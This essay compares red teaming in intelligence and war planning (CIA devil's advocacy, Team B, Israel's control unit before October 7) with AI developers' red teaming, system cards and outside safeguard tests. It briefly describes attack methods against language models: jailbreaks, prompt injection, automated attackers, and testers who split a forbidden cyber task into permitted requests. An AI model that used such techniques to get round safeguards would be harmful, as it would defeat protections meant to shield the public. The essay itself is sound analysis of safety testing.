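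A field experiment could avoid many of these problems. When TRADOC prepared to add red teams to Army headquarters from 2009, it could have randomly chosen which divisions got theirs first, then asked outside officers to grade plans from both groups without knowing which had faced a red team. The grades would have shown whether three officers with a charter could get a staff to fix weaknesses it would otherwise have left in, although they would not have shown which plans would win a war.

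## Case histories from intelligence and war planning

There is no field experiment on appointing people to challenge decisions with real stakes, so the evidence comes from case histories. A case is most useful when it shows who appointed the challengers, how independent they were, what they said, how leaders responded and what happened next. Few accounts include all of these details.

### The CIA after October 1973

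Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Two days earlier, the US agencies had called a major war unlikely in their joint watch report. On the day of the attack, the CIA argued in its bulletin that attacking made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. The agencies had seen both armies massing but interpreted the build-up as exercises or defence.

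William Colby, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when he wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that "somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge" to the consensus. Colby's staff put the idea to the agencies' joint board in December. An accompanying note correctly predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but would quarrel over the details.

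General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, began with small trials. In January 1974 he had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had tried an advocate three times. They spent most of that year on a formal proposal, which they based mainly on interviews with current and former managers of intelligence analysis, because the scheme could not work without them. Most of these managers, whose products an advocate would criticise, opposed making the role permanent.

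Some of their objections were practical. Deadlines for White House papers were often too short for another round of argument, and analysts could settle disagreements better among themselves while a paper was still being drafted. Others concerned the role itself. Managers expected an advocate to take increasingly extreme positions, since everyone would know it was an act. Nemeth later found something similar about how listeners treat role-players. One officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary paper when the agencies had no reason to think it was right.

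George Carver supervised the national intelligence officers, who were responsible for the government's main estimates. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. This is a good argument against an advocate who must oppose everything, but it is weaker against one who only looks for mistakes. Richard Shryock, whose division had written the proposal, thought the advocate should help analysts instead of giving policymakers a second opinion. He wanted someone who neither shared the experts' preconceptions nor read every incoming report. His view fits the failure of October 1973, when the experts had the relevant reports but misread them.

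The proposal acknowledged that the managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would work on the paper from beginning to end, and in the gravest cases Colby or the joint board would get a written report. But Carver, who was in charge of the estimates and disliked formal devil's advocacy, would decide when to appoint an advocate, so he could ensure that it seldom happened.

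No decision by Colby is known. The CIA got a standing unit of this kind only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later its director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" without waiting for the managers to agree.

### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby had wanted an automatic challenge, but he put off the request because he doubted that a temporary group of outsiders could do a more thorough job than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the exercise in 1976.

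Three "B teams" of outsiders examined the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts. Two of them, on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, worked constructively with the analysts and attracted little attention. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose its members. They were independent of the CIA, but they already believed that it underestimated the Soviet threat, as did many of the people who had pressed for the exercise, including General Graham.

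Pipes's team accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The team believed that Soviet leaders did not accept that a nuclear war would destroy both sides, and that they expected to be able to win one. Among other weapons forecasts, it said the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

Team B had far more influence than most red teams. The official estimate that year moved towards its position, and its findings leaked to the press soon after Jimmy Carter was elected president. Its reports later supplied arguments for the military build-up that began under Carter and grew under Ronald Reagan.

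Critics disputed the accuracy of the team's report. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency under Carter, checked its specific claims about weapons and concluded that all of them were wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution found that nearly all the team's criticisms of the CIA were mistaken and that its corrections of specific points always exaggerated the danger. Pipes still maintained in 2003 that the team had been right about Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed with him but acknowledged that the report contained errors.

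Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, offers a way to reconcile these verdicts. Soviet doctrine did call for seizing the advantage if a war came, which almost nobody had disputed. But planning to win a war doesn't mean wanting one, and there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. Pipes could be right about the doctrine and still mislead readers about the danger.

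Richards Heuer included Team A/Team B analysis in his textbook but regretted the technique's name, because the original exercise reminded him of "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". In 2005 the presidential commission on intelligence about Iraq's weapons recommended more contrarian teams, but warned that they must not always argue for the harder line, as Team B had. Before the Iraq war, a useful contrarian team would have argued that Saddam Hussein had no such weapons.

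### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel, unlike the CIA, created a permanent unit to challenge its intelligence assessments. In 1974 its military intelligence directorate, Aman, set up a small "control department", nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems true". Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, a commentary written soon after the attack of October 2023, traces the unit to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the 1973 war. The commission's larger aim was to end Aman's dominance over national assessments. It wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser from outside the military, and it wanted stronger analysis in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, according to Roll (2025) in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*. Most of these changes did not last, and Aman remained the leading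 assessor, with the control department as its internal critic.

The unit is fairly independent. It sees the same intelligence as Aman's research department, whose assessments it challenges, and its head, a colonel, reports directly to the chief of Aman. But the chief, who protects the unit, is also responsible for the research department and so has a stake in the assessments the unit criticises.

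Al Majalla's commentary claims that senior officials had stopped listening to the unit because it was so rarely right. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. If the research department is right 19 times out of 20 and the unit always argues the opposite, the unit will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Anyone who judges the unit by how often it is right will ignore it, even though the one case it gets right may be a war. In 2008 the unit's head conceded that few of its contrary assessments had proved correct. One that did concerned Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. Official assessments predicted severe violence, while the unit expected the armed group Hezbollah to keep the border fairly quiet, as it mostly did until 2006.

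By 2023 Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted calm. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the unit's head disputed this four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked. He wrote notes to decision-makers across the military and the government on 21 and 26 September, then made his case in a speech at Aman's annual assessment meeting on 26 September and in a debate before the chief of Aman the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

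This account rests on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, when he had every reason to stress his foresight. But he gave exact dates for notes that many people had received, and it would have been foolish to invent them, so he very probably sent the warnings. The warnings were general, and as reported they gave no date, method or scale for the confrontation. Hamas had started the last Gaza war, in 2021, by firing rockets at Jerusalem, and a reader in September 2023 could easily have imagined another rocket attack.

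Other people in Aman had much more specific evidence. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) recounts that Israeli officials obtained Hamas's plan for the attack almost a year in advance, and that military intelligence dismissed it as an aspiration. Young women conscripts who watched the border through surveillance cameras reported that Hamas fighters were practising attacks on mock-ups of border posts and tanks. Senior officers thought the fighters were just keeping up their skills and morale. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a sergeant in Aman who warned, days before the attack, that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings by saying, "It sounds imaginary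 to me."

The colonel could reach the country's leaders and had an argument about Hamas's motives, but his reported warnings mention neither the plan nor the rehearsals. The sergeant knew about both but could not get past middle-ranking officers. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* cites a former head of the unit, who holds that a strategic warning must draw on all sources instead of a few raw reports. A note that combined Hamas's motive, plan and rehearsals would have been much harder to dismiss than any warning that leaders or officers received.

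On 7 October Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military published its findings in February 2025. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, it concluded that nobody had discussed in depth the question "What if we are wrong?" In the months before the attack, some in Aman had begun to see Hamas's plan as a real basis for its operations, but senior intelligence officials never heard of this assessment. The Center for Israel Education lists a lack of critical internal review among the military's findings, although Aman had kept a unit for that purpose for nearly fifty years.

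These findings are compatible with the colonel's letter, since leaders can all receive a note without having to discuss it. The colonel was also challenging government policy as well as an intelligence estimate. Roll points out that the belief that Hamas was deterred owed much to Israel's political leaders, who had based their Palestinian policy on it.

Israel's response has so far concentrated on individuals and attitudes. Swan's *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the military dismissed an officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026) describes more intelligence officers in fighting units and a call for humility, scepticism and attention to junior soldiers. Better attitudes would help, but they may not last.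 Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026) notes that groupthink and contempt for the enemy returned before the October 7 attack even though Israel had studied the surprise of 1973 for decades.

### Red teams that play the enemy

An organisation can also weaken a challenge by controlling the test. In 2002 US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a large exercise to test its new ideas for fighting wars. The command billed it as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom to act. The Defense Science Board, citing concerns from that force's commander, called it "more demonstration than experiment" because the organisers had arranged events so as to rule out free play. The board did not describe the moves that the organisers prevented.

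Organisers can have good reasons to restrain a red team. If it destroys the blue force on the first morning, thousands of people have nothing to practise for the rest of the exercise. The organisers can restart the game, provided they record the first result and count it against the idea they were testing. The board said that an experiment can succeed even if the concept fails, as long as people learn from it. Joint Forces Command was poorly placed to be strict about this because it was developing the ideas it was testing. Ugaki had the same conflict of interest when he overruled the umpires before Midway.

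The missile defence organisations gave their teams of young engineers much more freedom but may still have gained little. They set up the red-team programme after the board warned in 1992 that they might be neglecting simple countermeasures. Each team had about half a dozen people and used commercial software, standard machine tools and ordinary electronics. A red team can give no clearer demonstration than a device that works in a flight test, but the board saw no clear effect on the missile defence programme.

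The board's description of similar teams suggests a possible reason. Their work usually contributed to the set of threats that the agency used to evaluate its system, but engineers designed the system against a different set, based on intelligence about what enemies actually had. A working decoy could therefore show up as a problem in an evaluation without engineers having to defeat it. The Air Force judged its own red team by whether the team's data had changed a development plan or a purchase, which was a more demanding standard. In one example, the Air Force limited initial production and got a better product from a later upgrade.

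The Navy's submarine security programme is the board's best example of a red team that lasted. In the mid-1980s it turned to evaluating what the intelligence agencies had discovered, and by 2003 it was also studying terrorism and the security of submarines in port. During the Cold War, it considered a submarine safe if it could survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear attack. Afterwards, the Navy thought in terms of days or months.

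Some of this success came from the programme's subject. The programme asked what was physically and operationally possible, so a dispute about detecting a submarine did not depend on anyone's reading of Soviet intentions. Its findings also helped the Navy's own submarine hunters, which gave it a second group of supporters. A team that doubts a general's political assumptions has neither advantage. The board's evidence of success is mostly that the programme survived and kept its funding. The board named no weakness that the programme had found and the Navy had fixed, perhaps because such details were secret.

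### Getting a challenge to a decision

The red team at US Central Command questioned the command's assumptions about Afghanistan and Syria. Gerber argues that dissenting views fail for lack of process, and rarely because of bad evidence. The planners, Gerber explains, had no clear way to develop a formal contingency plan without an explicit order, and no incentive to complicate work that was already complex. Nobody had to show the people who could have given that order any alternatives to the command's assumptions.

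President Kennedy used a much simpler process during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 27 October the State Department drafted a reply to a new letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and Attorney General, and the presidential counsel Ted Sorensen were among those who wanted to ignore that letter and answer an earlier one. The president sent them into another room to write their own version, compared the drafts and signed theirs. They were close to him but independent of the department whose draft they opposed, they believed the view they argued for, and they produced a letter he could sign. The board counts this as a successful red team, although the peaceful end of the crisis had other causes.

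Most commanders will not send their critics into the next room. Gerber's two rules are a more practical way to get a challenge considered. Commanders must hear a red team's findings, and planners must record why they reject any. Gerber models these rules on an intelligence directive that also requires analysts to identify their core assumptions and present credible alternatives.

The first rule might have helped at Central Command but would have made little difference in Israel, where the head of the devil's advocate unit apparently did reach the decision-makers. The second rule might have helped there. If Aman's research department had been required to answer his note of 21 September in writing, it would probably have replied that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza, feared retaliation and held exercises to keep up morale. Anyone who read that reply could have asked for the evidence about the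 exercises, which the sergeant had.

Planners could satisfy the rule with a stock phrase such as "considered and judged unlikely". Gerber's proposal has no equivalent of the Church's consultors, so the commander, who may favor the plan, would have to judge whether the answers were good enough. Written answers also take time, and a staff facing forty objections will answer most of them badly. Wilson's 1975 compromise suggests a sensible limit, requiring a full answer only where a mistake could do serious harm.

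### What the record leaves out

These cases give a strong impression that red teams are usually right and leaders usually ignore them, partly because of how people find cases. After a disaster, investigators search the files for warnings, and in a large organisation they will often find one, but nobody does this search after an ordinary year.

| | Leaders act on the challenge | Leaders set it aside |
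|---|---|---|
| **The challenge is right** | The failure doesn't happen, and it is hard to prove that it would have | A disaster follows, and investigators find the warning |
| **The challenge is wrong** | The organisation wastes money or attention, as with Team B's forecasts | Nothing happens, and people forget the challenge |

Israel's unit and the team at Central Command belong in the upper right corner. The Navy's programme may belong in the upper left, but no American missile submarine has had to survive a nuclear war, so the programme's value remains a matter of judgment. The lower right corner probably has the most cases, judging by what the head of the Israeli unit said in 2008, but very few of them appear in the literature.

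The Defense Science Board lists Pearl Harbor among its examples of unsuccessful red teams, yet describes no team that challenged the Japanese plan. It explains what a thorough red team "might have suggested", such as bombing the oil depots and dry docks instead of the battleships. That advice is good, but it relies on knowing how quickly the American fleet recovered.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Jones and Pinfold mention that the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover agents, once rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas fighters stormed the Gaza fence. Early accounts of a failure can instead understate the warnings. In *The October 7 Attack*, Wyss (2024) recalls that some early assessments claimed Israeli intelligence had received no warning.

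Researchers may never be able to count the failures that red teams averted, but they could count the challenges that proved wrong. The written reasons that Gerber wants would supply these missing cases. If a command recorded every challenge, its reason for any rejection and what happened afterwards, a reviewer could work out how often the red team had been right. In Israel's case, the record would show how many times the unit had warned about Hamas before its warning of September 2023.

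## How AI developers took up red teaming

AI developers borrowed red teaming mainly from computer security, where a red team is a group of people hired to break in. Developers' histories of red teaming mention the devil's advocate and the Army's school, but these have influenced AI testers much less. Developers have therefore adopted adversary emulation far more fully than adversarial review.

### From computer networks to chatbots

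Majumdar and colleagues trace security red teams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified computer systems. In the 1980s the agency began sending independent evaluators to attack those systems as an enemy would and report the weaknesses so they could be fixed. The US Air Force was already using "tiger teams", groups of specialists hired to test an organisation's defences, to break into its own computers in the early 1970s, though Majumdar and colleagues discuss such teams under the 1990s.

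A modern security red team usually has an objective, such as copying a company's payroll file. Its members might trick an employee into revealing a password, then move from that employee's computer to more important ones before the company's defenders notice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from penetration testing, in which experts look for weaknesses in a system without necessarily imitating an enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes red team exercises in its catalogue of security controls and defines them as simulated attempts by adversaries to compromise an organisation's systems. A team that read the security plan and questioned its assumptions would not meet that definition.

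Security specialists had good reasons to concentrate on attacks. The result of an attack leaves little to argue about, because a team either copies the payroll file or fails to. Attackers also need access only to the system and can work without the blue team's reasoning, which reviewers need. This is even more of an advantage with a chatbot, because a developer can give a tester a login without sharing any documents about why it believes the chatbot is safe. But the results are harder to judge, since people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

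*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), by Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft, defines red teaming as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would" and notes that Google calls its AI red team "ethical hackers". The paper also names the devil's advocate as an ancestor, comparing his search for holes in a candidacy for sainthood to a military red team's attempts to get through its own side's lines. But the devil's advocate also had a written exchange with the candidate's advocate, which has no equivalent in a security red team's work.

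### The first exercises

Miles Brundage and colleagues called on AI developers to run red team exercises in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims about their systems. They defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws "in a plan, organization, or technical system", which is broad enough to include adversarial review. But they added that red teams try to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods, and they modeled the exercises on those in computer security.

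Two years later, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated the attack in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive answers. The method found tens of thousands of them. People don't have to write each question, but the method can find only the offensive answers that the classifier recognises. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers train such classifiers on existing collections of conversations, which cover only some kinds of offensive reply.

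Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used people instead, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited several hundred crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly", according to Gillespie and colleagues. The workers talked to a model and then judged how harmful its replies were. Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks so that others could use them to test their own models.

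The crowdworkers attacked models of several sizes with different kinds of protection. Models trained on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other models showed no such trend. Few military red teams have produced a comparison of similar attackers facing systems with different defences. This comparison measured how well the defences worked, but not whether red teaming led Anthropic to make better decisions.

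Companies soon began to use red teams before releasing products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse of online services. Anthropic had specialists examine its Claude 2 model for national security risks but did not publish the details, which it considered too sensitive.

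Feffer and colleagues compared six of the early exercises, in which the testers were hand-picked experts, crowds, or language models. Crowds had limited time and could use the model only through its ordinary interface. Experts had more time and sometimes received a version without safeguards. Some organisations held one round of testing, while others used early results to decide what to examine next.

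The largest early exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. With the cooperation of the models' developers, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get leading language models to produce harmful content. The organisers removed many technical barriers so that people who couldn't program, including children, could take part. According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in AI outside the military and cybersecurity knew about red teaming when ChatGPT appeared less than a year earlier.

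### Official definitions

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually under controlled conditions and often with developers taking part. Red teams would use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

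The order's drafters very probably worked from Brundage and colleagues' definition, since the wording is so close, but they replaced "a plan, organization, or technical system" with "an AI system". This limited the red team to looking for faults in the model, whereas the earlier definition also allowed it to challenge a company's reasons for releasing the model.

The order required developers of models that posed serious risks to share their red-team results with the government. Feffer and colleagues observe that its definition of red teaming left open which risks a team should look for, who should be on the team and how it should report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

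In July 2024, NIST published voluntary guidance on generative AI that uses nearly the same definition but adds inaccurate outputs to the list of flaws. It distinguishes testing by the general public, by experts, by a mix of the two, and by people and AI systems together.

Since August 2025, the European Union's binding AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The article that imposes this duty doesn't use the term "red teaming", which appears as an example in an annex on technical documentation. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The EU rules therefore have a stronger requirement for independence than the American definitions, which mention only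 collaboration with developers. But the Act's testing duty, like those definitions, concerns the model, so a developer can meet it without appointing anyone to argue against a release.

### What Anthropic calls red teaming

Developers now describe much of their testing in system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, explains that these are technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system.

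Anthropic released its current leading model on 9 November 2026 under two names. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1 had described the company's testing of the previous version. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It used the term "red teaming" for work with quite different purposes, including one exercise in which nobody played an adversary.

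In Anthropic's expert red teaming, specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). They generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on whom Anthropic invites.

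Anthropic also held what it called a "beneficial red teaming" exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The exercise tested whether generalists with the model could match specialists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This is useful evidence about what the model can do, but the teams were solving a problem rather than attacking a system or criticising a plan.

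A similar exercise preceded the release of version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the new system card. There were two scenarios with 16 participants each, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic's tests of its safeguards are much closer to security red teaming. For Fable 5.1, another language model played the attacker and had up to 400 attempts at each task. It was told when Fable's safeguards had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automatic check then determined whether the attack had succeeded, for example by encrypting the files on a test computer.

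Outside contractors also attacked the safeguards. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and that 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. Neither obtained a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone. A third company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved only permitted work and that in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that its rules allowed. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack, but only with help from a less capable AI model. Anthropic said it expected such models to produce similar results on their own.

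Anthropic therefore umpired a test of its own product, as Ugaki did before Midway, although it disclosed the disputed results. Its ruling may be correct under its policy, but an adversarial reviewer would ask whether the policy is sound, given that someone can assemble an attack from answers it permits. The reviewer would also ask for evidence that weaker models could do as well on their own.

### What OpenAI and its testers report

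OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card has sections on the model's capabilities, its safeguards and "threat modeling", which means working out who might misuse a model and how. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attacks on the model under "Jailbreaks" and "Prompt Injection". A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. Searching system cards only for "red teaming" will therefore miss some of the relevant work.

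The clearest account of how an outside test affected the new model comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, calls its work an independent assessment, though much of it would count as AI red teaming. Its timetable was short:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
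| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

OpenAI gave SecureBio three versions of the same model. One had all its safeguards, and another lacked the separate classifiers that screen conversations about biology. The third, which OpenAI did not release, lacked both the classifiers and the model's own biological safeguards. When only the classifiers were off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test.

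This is better evidence of influence than most military red teams left, because SecureBio describes the weakness, the response and the result of a second test. The weakness would probably not have shown up in the finished product, since every version with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. SecureBio could find it only because OpenAI let it test versions without the outer layer of protection.

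The dates also show the limits of testing at this stage. SecureBio started three weeks before the release and finished four days before it, which left time to adjust refusals but very little to reconsider the release. OpenAI had already built the model by late October, and the officers at US Joint Forces Command would have wanted testing to start earlier. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a premortem before development begins and further challenges at each stage until the developer retires the system.

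### Who decides on release

OpenAI made the risk decisions itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by releasing the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet, rather than withholding it.

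Anthropic also keeps the decision to launch a model. It writes that outside evaluators' input contributes to that decision and to its risk judgments, which fits the requirement that a red team only advise. Independence and protection for dissent are less secure, because the company can choose its contractors and decide what access they get. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees who red team their own company's products may be unable to refuse the work, and that confidentiality agreements may prevent them from raising concerns publicly.

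Some outside tests examine how the model itself behaves instead of how people might misuse it. OpenAI lists evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's 5.1 model for its ability to speed up AI research. These groups judge the models independently, but they don't have to act as attackers or argue against a release.

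Anthropic's 5.1 card also includes Claude's review of the company's alignment assessment. This is closer to adversarial review because it examines the company's assessment of the model. But Anthropic trained Claude, and Claude is also the subject of the assessment, so it is far less independent of Anthropic than the promoter was of the candidate's supporters.

Outsiders sometimes challenge a developer's reasoning without being asked. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. The Defense Science Board would have called this "free red teaming". More formal outside reviews of developers' risk reports have also begun to appear.

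The table compares these practices with the board's types of red team.

| Practice | Nearest type of red team | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and automated attackers try to defeat Fable's safeguards | Surrogate adversary | Anthropic rules on disputed breaches |
| Experts use a Claude model to develop catastrophic scenarios | Surrogate adversary | They measure the help an attacker would get and leave the safeguards untested |
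| Biologists plan a defence against a crop disease | None | Nobody plays an adversary or challenges a plan |
| SecureBio tests GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards | Surrogate adversary, with some independent judgment | It tests the model shortly before release, after the main decisions about building it |
| METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute evaluate models | Other independent judgment | They test a model's abilities or behaviour and need not oppose its release |
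| Claude reviews Anthropic's alignment assessment | Devil's advocate, in part | The developer trained the reviewer, which is also the subject of the assessment |

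## What studies of AI red teams have found

In system cards, developers give their own account of red teaming. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of researchers looked for other accounts, mostly by interviewing testers. Their studies can describe how testers work and what gets in their way, but not how much safer the products became, because none of them compared red-teamed products with others.

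### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of their 2024 survey whether AI red teaming is "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They examined the six early exercises and 104 research papers, using only public sources.

All six exercises exposed problematic behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers published specific examples of what the testers had found in only three cases, and none published the full cost. The researchers often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a problem. Developers' responses to the research papers were no clearer. One group told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, then published its paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after the paper came out. Feffer and colleagues describe even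 this as a rare exception, since most of the published weaknesses persisted.

They also objected to what researchers chose to test. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harm, and 19 only with "consentive" ones, such as leaks of private data, which hardly anyone would defend. They argued that too much attention to disputed harms produces models that refuse innocent requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke. But their dissentive group includes bomb-making instructions as well as hate speech, so the count is a poor measure of how much effort went into trivial harms.

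They argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on theater, which is a narrower accusation than the title suggests. They acknowledged that companies might be doing effective work in private, and noted that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

The exercises date from the first years of chatbots, and reporting has improved since then. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, included the correction and second test that the survey found missing. OpenAI still released the model, although it met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A developer that never withholds a model may be fixing every serious fault in time, or it may be ignoring some of them. Outsiders can tell which only if they see both the red team's findings and the developer's responses.

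### Who employs the testers

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews from August 2023 to May 2024 with company staff, consultants, academics and participants in public events. They also observed three such events, including the one at DEF CON. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) ran the project. They recruited interviewees through their own contacts and did not aim for a representative sample.

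Developers often pay outside testers, and one interviewee, an expert on AI policy, wanted governments and charitable foundations to pay them instead, to remove the conflict of interest. Developers also often require testers to sign confidentiality agreements, so that they can safely show them unfinished models. But some contracted testers didn't tell the company about a safety problem because they might later want to write about it, and feared that this would break the agreement if they had already discussed it with the company.

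According to Singh and colleagues, an auditor must have no stake in the organisation under review, whereas a red team is supposed to help that organisation and mainly needs independence of mind. The Navy's submarine programme had this kind of independence, although the Navy paid for it. So testers can be independent even if the developer pays them, but they need enough standing to disagree with the people who built the product.

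*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) suggests that many testers lack that standing. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming at technology companies, outside contractors, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who hopes for a permanent job is in a weaker position than the engineers the Defense Science Board worried about, who had to challenge a former boss.

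In a 2024 essay that is not based on a particular empirical study, Gillespie and colleagues place the work of AI red teams in the history of content moderation, the checking of posts on social media. Social media companies at first relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced. AI companies that draw up lists of harms internally could repeat this mistake.

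The essay also describes the strain on testers, who may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker for hours and can suffer "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics. People who need help do not always ask for it, though organisers of one public event took it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call.

Some of the Chinese testers had similar experiences. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. A woman at an e-commerce company said that after men resigned or complained that checking AI-generated pornography affected their health, managers gradually gave the work to women. This is unfair, and a company that treats red teaming as an unpleasant chore for junior staff will probably also struggle to keep anyone experienced enough to challenge its engineers.

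### Whether testers can question the launch

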